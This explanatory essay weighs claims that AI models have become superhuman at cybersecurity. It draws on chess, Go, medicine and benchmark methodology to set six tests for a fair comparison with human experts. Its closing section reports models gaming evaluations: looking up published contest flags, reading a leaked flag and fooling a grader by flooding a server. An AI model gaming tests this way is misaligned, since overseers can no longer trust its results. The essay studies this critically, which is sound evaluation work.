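# Have AI systems become superhuman at cybersecurity, and what counts as superhuman in one field?

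## The claim, the work it covers and the tests behind it

Cybersecurity is the practice of protecting computers, networks and data from break-ins, sabotage and theft. Much of the work involves deliberate attacks, because companies pay specialists to find weaknesses in their products before criminals do, using much the same methods. For decades people did this work, with automated tools for narrow tasks. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now read program code, operate security tools and carry out attacks that have several stages. In 2026 some of the companies that build these models began comparing them with the best human experts.

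In conversation, people tend to say that "AI is now superhuman at hacking". Companies' public versions of the claim are more careful, and they differ from one another.

### Three public claims

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and a programme that let selected organisations use it to secure their software. In the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI models can now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities", which implies that the most skilled humans are still ahead. It also described frontier models (the most capable of the day) as "becoming competitive with the best humans", which implies that they had not fully caught up. Both statements are about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, not cybersecurity as a whole.

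Anthropic supported the claim with flaws that the model had found, some of them after decades of human review, and with a benchmark on which the model beat Anthropic's previous best. It cited no head-to-head trial against people. The old flaws are an indirect comparison, because many reviewers had the chance to find them and didn't. But it is hard to know how closely any of those reviewers looked at the faulty lines, and a first-rate researcher given the same weeks and money might have found the flaws too.

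The boldest wording had come earlier in the year, from a team led by the Spanish security company Alias Robotics. In *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026) define cybersecurity superintelligence as the threshold at which AI "surpasses the best humans across virtually all cyber disciplines". It must do so across industry sectors and under real-world constraints, such as partial information and opponents who adapt. They write in the abstract that the paper "documents the emergence of such capability", but in the introduction they describe a trajectory toward it, and near the end they list barriers that remain. One is that true autonomy, meaning that decisions are handed over to the system, is still out of scope in real-world incident response.

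They base their argument on three systems. With PentestGPT (2023), a language model gave advice and a person typed the commands. With CAI (2025), the AI carried out the whole job. They hold that CAI was still not superhuman, because a system that matches experts but works many times faster still reasons only as well as the experts do. So the third system, G-CTR (2026), adds a calculation from game theory, the mathematics of choosing well against an opponent. A language model maps the routes an attacker could take, an algorithm computes the best strategies for attacker and defender on that map, and the result is added to the AI's instructions as advice.

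The claim that AI has passed human level depends on this last step, which has the weakest evidence. The paper shows that AI attackers and defenders did better with game-theoretic guidance than without it, but this only compares AI systems with each other. In the paper's comparison of CAI with people on contest problems, people were faster in two of the seven categories. The paper therefore supports the claim that AI is moving toward superhuman ability much better than the claim that it has already reached it.

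OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made a claim of another sort. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, the company announced that its forthcoming model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. The level comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for deciding when a model could contribute to severe harm, by which it means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model rated "High" makes existing dangers significantly worse, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. "Critical" stands for a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

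- With suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human intervention. ("Hardened" means fitted with extra protections.)
- It can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from beginning to end when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

These conditions require the model to work without human help, but they don't compare its performance with people's. The same framework does make such a comparison for AI self-improvement, where the Critical level mentions a "superhuman research-scientist agent". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, gives human experts' scores for comparison on several of the biology tests but none on the cybersecurity tests.

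The threshold measures how dangerous a model is, which depends on more than how its skill compares with people's. A model only as good as a strong professional could meet the threshold, because it would work unattended and in as many copies as someone would pay for, while one better than every living person at spotting flaws might not if it needed a person to guide it through the rest of the work.

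*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, called the Critical cyber threshold "extremely high". OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said only that the company could not rule out Critical for Astra. OpenAI gave a definite rating after more tests.

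The rating is hard to interpret partly because it depends on what counts as "hardened". OpenAI's own experts considered a browser and an operating system that Astra broke to be hardened, but OpenAI's system card reports that the outside testing firm Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. A later model's "Critical" rating may also use a different definition, since OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

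Anthropic ranked models below the most skilled people, Alias Robotics described a goal, and OpenAI rated a risk. Even together, these claims do not establish that AI is better than every human at cybersecurity.

### Five kinds of work

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how someone has set it up, that lets a person do something they should not be able to do. For example, the programmer of an image viewer might forget to check the size of an image, so a malformed file makes the program crash. Finding such flaws is the first kind of work. If the people who maintain the program don't yet know about a flaw, it is called a zero-day because they have had zero days to repair it.

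The second kind of work is writing exploits, which means turning a flaw into a working way to gain access or control. A crash may be only a nuisance, but with an exploit, opening the image lets an attacker run commands on the machine. This step is often harder than finding the flaw because modern systems have protections designed to stop a crash from becoming anything worse. Many real flaws never yield an exploit. Anthropic's sentence and OpenAI's first condition both combine finding and exploiting flaws, though a system could be excellent at one and mediocre at the other.

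An exploit may get an attacker into one machine, but what the attacker wants is usually on another. Attacking networks means exploring from the first machine, gaining further access, moving between machines and recovering from dead ends until the goal is within reach. This depends more on planning and persistence than on a single insight, and it may not require a new flaw. OpenAI's second condition falls under this kind of work.

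Defenders do the remaining two kinds of work. Fixing flaws means changing the code to remove them without breaking anything else. Detecting and responding to intruders means watching a network for signs of trouble, deciding which alarms are real, and getting the attacker out. Neither Anthropic's claim nor OpenAI's threshold covers either kind of work. Governments have begun to try AI in defence. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British case study, describes an effort by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre to find out how frontier models can safely help defend public bodies.

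Specialists often divide the field by technique instead. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), exploitation, cryptography, forensics (such as tracing an intruder) and hardware, among others. The same technique can be used in more than one of the five kinds of work. A reverse engineer, for example, may be looking for flaws or analyzing an attacker's software. Some security work falls outside all five, such as teaching employees not to give their passwords to impostors.

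### Agents, scaffolds and effort

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text, so it needs a way to act before it can attack or defend anything. An agent is a model that runs tools and commands in a loop to pursue a goal with little or no human help. It issues a command, then uses the output to choose the next step. The scaffold is the software around the model that makes this possible by giving it tools, memory and instructions.

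Test results depend on the scaffold as well as the model. For its trials on real software, OpenAI ran Astra in the standard scaffold of Codex, its coding agent, with web access and up to 64 subagents, which are agents that take on parts of the job. The same model with poorer tools may do much worse. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because a different scaffold or a longer run might produce better results.

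A model's effort can be measured in tokens, the chunks of text it reads and writes, which are often about the size of a short word. A token budget limits how many tokens a model may use in one attempt, roughly as a time limit does for a person. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, charts how far models get through a simulated attack as they use more tokens, up to 100 million in some runs.

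Other testers cap time or money. In their benchmark runs, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues allowed at most 300 interactions per attempt and 245 minutes and $40 per problem, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Any claim that a model solved a problem is therefore conditional on the time, money and number of tries the testers allowed.

### Four kinds of test

Competitors in a contest, usually a capture the flag (CTF), work on set problems. Each problem hides a string of text, the flag, which earns points for whoever recovers it. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a set scoring method, which testers can run on one model after another without human participants. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks and defence. A trial on real systems targets software or hardware that people use, and nobody has planted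 a flaw for the agent to find.

One tester may use several kinds of test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on small self-contained tasks, then on whole attacks that required it to plan and recover from failures, and then on real software and hardware.

Each kind of test leaves something out. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. OpenAI retired two that it had used for the High rating, including an in-house CTF, because they were saturated, meaning the best models scored too close to full marks to be told apart. If a benchmark is built on old flaws, a model may also have read about them in training.

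Ranges avoid some of that, but they are simplified. AISI has described its own as chains of machines and weaknesses where the attacker starts with a way into the network, faces no active defenders and isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. An agent can therefore do well even if it is clumsy and easy to detect.

Trials on real systems come closest to actual security work, provided that the people supervising don't help the model. In OpenAI's trials, experts supervised Astra for safety and checked its results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer its research. Without that rule, nobody could tell how much of a success was the model's own work.

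### The models

Most of the evidence concerns six models, five of them from OpenAI:

- GPT-5 (OpenAI), August 2025.
- Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic), 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations and did not release it to the general public.
- GPT-5.5 (OpenAI), first half of 2026.
- GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), mid-2026.
- GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), 3 September 2026, the release date in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).
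- GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), 17 November 2026, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company presents it as the model for its customers' hardest projects.

Testers often examine a slightly different version of a model from the one customers get. Public versions refuse many requests for help with attacks, and separate software blocks more, so testers measuring what a model can do often work with these safeguards off. Some of OpenAI's published Astra results come from Daybreak Blue, its restricted access for defenders, rather than from the default product.

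Results for Mythos Preview describe what Anthropic had in spring 2026. By October it was offering approved security teams newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

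## Deciding what would count as superhuman in one field

Anthropic, Alias Robotics and OpenAI each used a different standard, so anyone judging whether AI is superhuman at cybersecurity has to define "superhuman" before looking at the results. Otherwise it is too easy to choose a definition that the results already meet.

The main choice is which people the system must beat. The others are how large its lead must be, how much that lead can cost, how much of the field it must cover, how reliable it must be, and whether it must hold up against opponents who look for weaknesses. People have already argued over most of these questions in games and medicine, where the cases are easier to follow.

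### Whom to beat

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a scale. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rank AI systems by the share of skilled people they outperform. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks.) Above "No AI", the scale has five levels:

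| Level | Standard | Examples with a narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) |
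| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | Stockfish (chess), AlphaFold (protein structures) |

From level 2 up, the percentiles cover only adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, that means people who are literate and fluent in it. This restriction matters a lot in a specialised field. Far fewer than one person in a hundred can find a flaw in a web browser, so a system that could barely do it would beat 99% of humanity if the percentiles included everyone.

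Even among specialists, it can be hard to say which percentile a system has reached. CheXNet, a 2017 model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, did better than three of the four radiologists in its study. If those four were a random sample of the profession, the 95% confidence interval for the share of radiologists the model beats runs from about 19% to 99%, so four radiologists are too few to place it at the 75th percentile. One radiologist also beat the model, which raises the question of whether a superhuman system must beat every specialist. If it must, a system that only one person in the world could beat would become superhuman when that person retired.

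Morris and colleagues' top level requires a system to outperform everyone, but in security nobody can check this directly. Some of the best hackers presumably work for intelligence agencies or criminal groups and don't publish their results, whereas chess has public ratings that include the world's best players. In practice, "the best people" in security has to mean the best people anyone has measured.

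The best individual may also be the wrong comparison. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets the bar for artificial superintelligence at outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and doing so in perhaps a tenth of the time. One reason for such a high bar is that a single AI system may run as millions of copies, which makes it hard to say whether it is more like an individual or an organisation. These numbers are far too large for a test of one field, but the same reasoning applies. When a system splits a job among dozens of subagents, a good human team is a more natural comparison than one person.

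The standard also depends on what technology the human team may use. Genewein and colleagues point out that people become more capable as their technology improves, so the standard keeps rising. In the extreme case, people could win any contest by first building a superintelligence to do the task. Their definition therefore limits the human experts to the technology of 2010. Morris and colleagues leave this open and suspect that the answer depends on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they might compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative.

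For security, a reasonable compromise is to let people use their ordinary tools, such as debuggers, scanners and programs that feed software malformed input, but not AI agents. Without these tools, they would be weaker than any professional is at work. If they also had AI agents, the trial would measure whether a person still adds anything to what the AI can do alone. Genewein and colleagues consider this comparison as an alternative definition of superintelligence and note that it sets a higher bar.

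### How large a lead

The table places Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, only at the second-highest level. But *AI as IA* (2025) gives it as an example of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls domain-specific superintelligence, a system that vastly surpasses people in one area. Since nobody disputes the result of the match, the two classifications can both make sense only if they differ on how much a narrow win should count.

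Chess players measure margins with Elo ratings. If players A and B have the ratings Ra and Rb, then A's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal ratings give 0.5. The best engines have a rating of about 3700 and the best human about 2837, so the exponent is (2837 − 3700)/400, or about −2.16, and the engine's expected score is about 0.99. Over 100 games the human could hope for one or two draws. Deep Blue's estimated rating, about 2850, gives it an expected score of 0.52 against the same human, which is close to a coin toss.

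Engines mostly play other engines, so their ratings may not be exactly comparable to people's. But even if the engine's rating were 200 points too high, its expected score would still be 0.98.

Security has no rating list built on thousands of games, so a judge has to estimate the margin from results on tasks. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes a formula for this. For each family of tasks, the tester takes the average quality of the AI's work, qA, and that of a group of experts working under the same constraints, qH, and calculates

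m = (qA − qH)/(s/√n)

where n is the number of tasks and s is the standard deviation of the differences between the two. The AI has a clear lead if m reaches a threshold such as 2, which corresponds to about 95% confidence.

The formula shows whether a lead is likely to be real, but not whether it is big. Suppose s is 10 points. With 25 tasks, the AI needs an average lead of 4 points to reach the threshold, but with 2,500 tasks it needs only 0.4. So a judge also needs the raw lead, in units that people care about, such as flaws found per week.

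Go, the board game in which two players surround territory with stones, has a more tangible measure. The gap between two players is the number of extra stones the weaker one needs at the start for an even game. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the top-ranked human, played three games with a two-stone head start against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The two stones were worth about 17 points, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns. Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points. He won the third by 11.5 points by avoiding fights and concentrating on territory, according to Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 '인간승리'…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026).

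Shin's win suggests, though from only three games, that KataGo's lead over the best human is worth about two stones or less when the program has so little time to think. It doesn't show that people have caught up. In the official matches on even terms, Lee Sedol lost 4–1 to an AI in 2016 and Ke Jie lost 3–0 in 2017. An estimate of the lead is much more informative than the word "superhuman", and it would be good to have a similar estimate for security.

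### How much of the field

In 2019 an OpenAI system beat OG, the world champions at the video game Dota 2, and went on to win more than 99% of its games against the public. Two teams of five play Dota 2, and each player controls a hero with its own powers. OpenAI allowed only a small selection of the heroes in these games. Much of the skill is knowing how the heroes combine with and counter one another, so the system beat the champions at a reduced version of their game.

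A restriction like this is easy to forget once the result is in the headlines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that the party making the claim chooses the set. Someone can also enlarge or narrow the set afterward. This doesn't make the result false, but it limits what the result shows.

Chess engines can't play variants with different rules unless someone retrains them. Few people hold that against them, since the rules define chess. Cybersecurity has no rulebook that defines which tasks belong to it, so an average over whatever tasks a tester has chosen can be very misleading.

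The comparison between people and the AI agent CAI on contest problems is a good example. Across all 54 problems, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found the agent 11 times faster. But the agent was 938 times faster in forensics and 774 times faster in reverse engineering, while people were about twice as fast in cryptography. Two-thirds of the people's total time went on problems labelled "very easy". Without those, the agent's overall advantage falls from 11 times to about 4, and on the hardest problems people needed only about two-thirds of the agent's time. (The people's total for the very easy problems is nearly ten days, which raises the question of whether they were working the whole time.)

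A better summary would be the share of task families in which the AI has a clear lead. This share is coverage on the Kardashev-style scale, whose highest level requires the AI to lead experts in every family. CAI led in five of seven families when measured by speed alone.

Morris and colleagues separate performance, which is how well a system does a task, from generality, which is how wide a range of tasks it can do, so a system such as Stockfish can be both superhuman and narrow. Their scale has only two degrees of generality, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this as another yes-or-no distinction and proposed five degrees instead. More degrees could be useful in cybersecurity, which is a single field but includes work as different as finding a flaw and evicting an intruder. The simplest solution is to judge each kind of work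 separately. Even skill in all of them might not predict ability outside security.

### How often it works, and at what price

Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it draws better than most people. They don't rate it higher, because it also draws hands with the wrong number of fingers and writes illegible text. So on their scale, bad failures count against a system even if its typical work is very good.

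How much failures should count in security depends on the job. If an agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts to write an exploit, its chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. As long as failures have little consequence, that is nearly as good as being dependable, because a working exploit is easy to recognise and the attacker needs only one. Reliability matters more for repairs, because if one patch in twenty breaks the program, somebody has to check all twenty. It also matters more during an intrusion, because an intruder who sets off an alarm on the first attempt may not get a second.

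Repeated attempts also cost money. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual logic puzzles on which paid online workers averaged about 64%. A single attempt by the model cost about $3, less than the $5 or so it costs to have a person solve a puzzle. But the model's score depended on 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, which cost about $3,000 per puzzle.

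Findings about cost go out of date quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year since 2023. At the faster rate, a $3,000 result would cost $30 two years later.

A system can also be cheaper than people without being better. CAI was cheaper in every category of problem, including the two in which it was slower. Its fees totaled $109, compared with an estimated $17,218 for the people at about $49 an hour, although that estimate depends on how accurately their hours were recorded. For a company with millions of lines of old code to check, a system slightly worse than an expert at a hundredth of the price may be more useful than one slightly better at the same price as the expert. A spy agency that wants one exploit no person could write would probably prefer the better one.

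### Opponents who look for weaknesses

By 2022 most people considered the contest between humans and Go programs over. Then Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program only to beat KataGo. Programs like KataGo learn by playing against themselves. The attacking program instead played a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own side of the games, and could use KataGo's neural network to predict the replies. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings strong enough to beat any human professional. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the attacker still won 72% of games.

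Yet the attacker is a poor Go player. *Human games*, a page of the project's match records, describes how Tony Wang, a member of the team and a novice at Go, beat it convincingly. The test was flawed because the attacker wasn't using an accurate model of its human opponent. So a novice can beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. Elo ratings can't represent this, because they rank every player on a single scale from weak to strong.

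The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of stones, then surrounds the ring of stones that KataGo has formed. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% until a move or two before it loses the ring. Its developer, David Wu, gave a likely explanation in the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. A group of stones survives only while it has empty points next to it, and the network seems to count those points by passing tallies from stone to neighbouring stone. In a ring, the tallies can travel all the way round, so the network counts the same points repeatedly. Wu estimated that large rings like this come up in fewer than one game in a thousand, so KataGo had little chance to learn from the mistake. People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, used it to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, another leading program.

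Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to fix the problem:

- KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training, after which the original attacker stopped winning. A newly trained attacker beat this version in 91% of games with a different trick.
- The researchers put a version of KataGo through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to learn from each other. A new attacker won 81% of games against the result, after less than 5% of the defender's training.
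- They built a Go program on another type of neural network. It lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker.

The first two figures come from games in which KataGo searched 512 positions per move, enough to be superhuman but far fewer than it can search. When it searched 4,096, the attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4%. But a different attacker still won 42% of games against the same nine-round version of KataGo when that version searched 65,536. The researchers found it easy to defend against any one attack, but none of the defences held up against an opponent who could train a new attack.

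People who know this work disagree about what to call such programs. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Adam Gleave, who took part in both studies, says that the team has started to say "typically superhuman". Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* goes further and doesn't call a program superhuman as long as strong amateurs can beat it. One commenter objected that a program had found the trick, using a great deal of computation, and that people merely copied it. The essay's author replied that a chess player who prepares with a computer still gets credit for the win. Whether or not that is right for sport, it seems right for security, where attackers use any method that works and the victim is harmed no matter who discovered it.

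Robustness differs from reliability because an opponent can look for the cases where a system fails and exploit them. A comment under *At what point is Ai judged to have “superhuman performance”* explains the difference. If an AI succeeds 95% of the time and the best human 90%, people will often call the AI superhuman, which may be fair when nobody is working against it. But if an opponent can steer the AI into the other 5%, it may lose every time. A detection system that misses only one intrusion in a thousand will do much worse once intruders learn which kind it misses, because they can keep using that kind. AI attackers are vulnerable in the same way, since defenders can study their habits and set traps.

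The same comment suggests reporting both the highest-ranked opponent whom the AI beats more than 40% of the time and the lowest-ranked opponent who beats the AI more than 60% of the time. No human would beat a top chess engine that often, but an amateur who knew the trick might well have beaten the 2022 version of KataGo that often.

### One word for several measurements

A system can be ahead of or behind people in so many ways that there is a case for dropping the word "superhuman." It reduces several measurements to a yes or no, and it doesn't distinguish a system that does a task better than anyone alive for $10,000 from one that beats the average person for pennies. Narrower questions are easier to settle, such as whether a system can break into a particular browser within a week and without help.

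Some cases are clear. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) says that calling a machine superhuman always involves some subjective judgement, but that people now widely accept the label for the top chess engines, though they didn't always. A top engine beats the best human by a huge margin in ordinary play, and nobody has found a trick that reverses the result. When a system is ahead on everything that matters, calling it superhuman leaves out very little, because the verdict is the same however the measurements are weighted. The paper's own definition of a superhuman AGI similarly requires it to outperform a human player in at least one game, never do worse than that player in any other, and never play in a way that experts judge below average.

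The word "superhuman" is hard to apply when a system leads on some measurements and trails on others, as one would expect in a field as varied as security. So it makes sense to keep the word but define it strictly. To count as superhuman at one kind of security work, a system should clearly and dependably outperform the best people across all of that work. A high price doesn't disqualify a system, but it should be reported with the verdict. A system that meets these conditions but still has weaknesses that opponents can exploit is, in Wu's phrase, superhuman on average.

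That gives six tests:

1. Comparator: Did the system beat the best individuals or teams that anyone has measured, while they had their usual tools but no AI agents?
2. Margin: Is the lead too big to be luck, and how big is it in units that matter in practice?
3. Breadth: Does the lead hold for each main type of task in the work, including the hard ones, or only for an average over tasks that the tester chose?
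4. Reliability: How often does a single attempt succeed, and how much harm does a failed one do?
5. Cost: How much money, time and computing did the result take, counting all the failed attempts, and what would people have charged for the same work?
6. Robustness: Does the lead survive once opponents have studied the system and adapted to it?

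## Making a fair comparison between AI and people

Most of the six tests need a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Without one, it's hard to tell whether an agent that solves 60% of the problems is far ahead of every professional or far behind most of them. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, therefore treats an adequate human comparison as necessary for interpreting claims about what AI can do.

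But a human baseline can mislead too, because it depends on how people are tested. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, asked 100 people online to answer questions about images under different conditions. When people saw an image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, they got 67% right, and 13 of 20 AI models beat them. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81% right, and only 6 of the same 20 models beat them on the same images. A cybersecurity trial involves many more choices about test conditions.

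### Recruiting the people

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities. They wrote it for chemistry and biology but say it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. Under the standard, testers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers found them, how much time and which tools they had, what motivated them to do well and how uncertain their scores are.

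These requirements draw heavily on Wei and colleagues' 2025 work on human baselines. As McCaslin and colleagues summarise it, many published baselines rest on too few people to be reliable. Some reports say a model is above the "human average" without saying which humans. Testers also sometimes shorten the human version of a test to save money, which makes the human and AI scores less comparable.

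Kang and colleagues found similar gaps when they checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of image questions. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score but not the number of people behind it. Only one paper stated a time limit. Readers can't tell whether the studies with missing details were careful.

A comparison with too few people can miss the professionals who are better than an AI system. Suppose a system is better than 90% of professionals, and a tester compares it with ten chosen at random. The system has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of beating all ten, and its makers could then truthfully say that it had beaten every expert in the trial. The tester would need at least 29 people to bring that chance below 5%, or at least 299 if the system were better than 99% of professionals.

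Nobody is likely to recruit 299 experts, so a trial meant to include the best people has to seek them out, preferably through records that outsiders can check, such as contest results and public credit for finding security flaws.

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a university's network. They recruited the professionals through word of mouth, security communities and professional organisations, and relied on their own reports of their experience. The best professional scored 111 on the researchers' scale and the weakest scored 25. The best agent came second with 95, so it would have come first if the top scorer had not taken part.

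The experts' motivation also matters, because those who stop trying once they've found the easy flaws will make any AI system look better than it is. Each professional in that trial received a flat $2,000, whatever they found. McCaslin and colleagues recommend strong incentives and give bonuses for higher scores as an example.

### Time, money and tools

Lin and colleagues gave people and agents the same type of virtual machine and asked people to work for at least ten hours. They ran their own agent, ARTEMIS, for 16 hours but scored only the first ten. This is a sensible way to equalise time, but ten hours of an agent's work isn't equivalent to ten hours of a person's. ARTEMIS ran as many as eight subagents at once, while each person worked alone.

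No comparison can equalise every resource, so a tester has to decide which one matters for the question and report the rest. Someone who wants to know how much warning defenders would get should equalise hours. A company deciding whom to hire cares more about money, so it should compare the cost per success, which is the total cost divided by the number of successes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the total must include failed attempts, recovery from errors and reviewing the results. If an agent costs $4 per try and succeeds once in four tries, each success costs $16, excluding the cost of review.

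Tools can matter as much as skill. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to analyse a graphical program on a text-only machine. The program wouldn't start, and the agent spent the rest of its budget trying to fix that. A person at an ordinary desktop wouldn't have had the problem. A fair comparison should also account for internet access, because a person who can search for documentation has an advantage over an agent that can't.

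A low token budget also limits what a model can do. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute allows 2.5 million tokens for each of its shorter cyber tasks, compared with up to 100 million on its simulated networks. Under the lower limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare newer models with older ones, and because without it the scores are too high to measure progress. That is reasonable for tracking models, but in a comparison with people it would understate the model's ability, just as stopping experts partway through a task would understate theirs.

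The opposite mistake is to let an agent run until it stops improving and compare it with people who had to stop after ten hours. It's better to record both sides' scores as their effort increases, so readers can see whether either side was still improving when time ran out.

### Counting several tries

Suppose an agent has a chance p of solving a task on each try. It fails a try with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, it fails all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

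pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent with a 30% chance of success per try has a 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%, chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. A company could describe the same agent as succeeding 30% or 83% of the time. The chance that all five tries succeed, which researchers write as pass^k, is 0.3^5, or about 0.2%. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) explains that a wide gap between the chance of at least one success and the chance of succeeding every time means that success depends heavily on luck.

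The formula works for one task at a time and can be badly wrong when applied to an average over many tasks. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 250 tasks that involved finding and repairing software flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 64.2% of its tries. Applying the formula to that average gives an estimate that Astra would solve 98% of the tasks at least once in four tries, but it solved 72.8%. The estimate was too high because the tasks differed in difficulty. Astra solved 138 of them on all four tries and 68 on none, so extra tries helped only with the remaining 44.

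A run of failures does not prove that a task is impossible for the agent either. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes this point about tasks with no observed success. An agent with a 26% chance of success per try would still fail ten tries in a row about 5% of the time.

Many tries are a fair advantage when failures do little harm and success is easy to recognise, as when someone tests an exploit on a private copy of a program. A successful repair is harder to recognise. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues note that a patch can block the known attack and still leave variants of it open. If an agent produces five patches and only the tester's hidden checks reveal which one is right, a pass@5 score credits the agent with a choice that its user would have had to make.

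Allowing many tries is also unfair when a failure changes the situation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that the usual calculation assumes earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged. But an intruder who fails may alert a defender. Suppose each try has a 30% chance of success, and each failure has a 50% chance of alerting the defender, who then shuts the intruder out for good. The intruder gets a second try only if the first fails unnoticed, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. The second try therefore adds only 0.35 × 0.3, or 10.5 percentage points, to the chance of success, and each later try adds about a third as much as the one before. Over five tries the total is 46% instead of 83%, and even unlimited tries would barely raise it.

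A person who works on a problem for ten hours tries many things and abandons most of them, so the session shouldn't count as one quick guess. Giving an agent credit if any of five separate runs succeeds is more like having five experts work alone on the same problem and giving credit if any of them solves it.

### Leaked answers

A model can know the answer to a test from its training data, or it can find the answer during the test. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, searched its records for cases where models had found answers during tests. In a few cases, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 had looked up published solutions to old contest problems and submitted the flags. On the same set of problems, agents also found a flag accidentally left in a configuration file they could read.

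CAISI also found agents fooling the automatic scoring. One task required a model to make a server stop responding by exploiting a particular flaw. GPT-4o overwhelmed the server with data instead, and the scoring program accepted the result. Such successes were mostly rare, but attempts are common. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model checked tried to cheat at least some of the time, so AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing scores.

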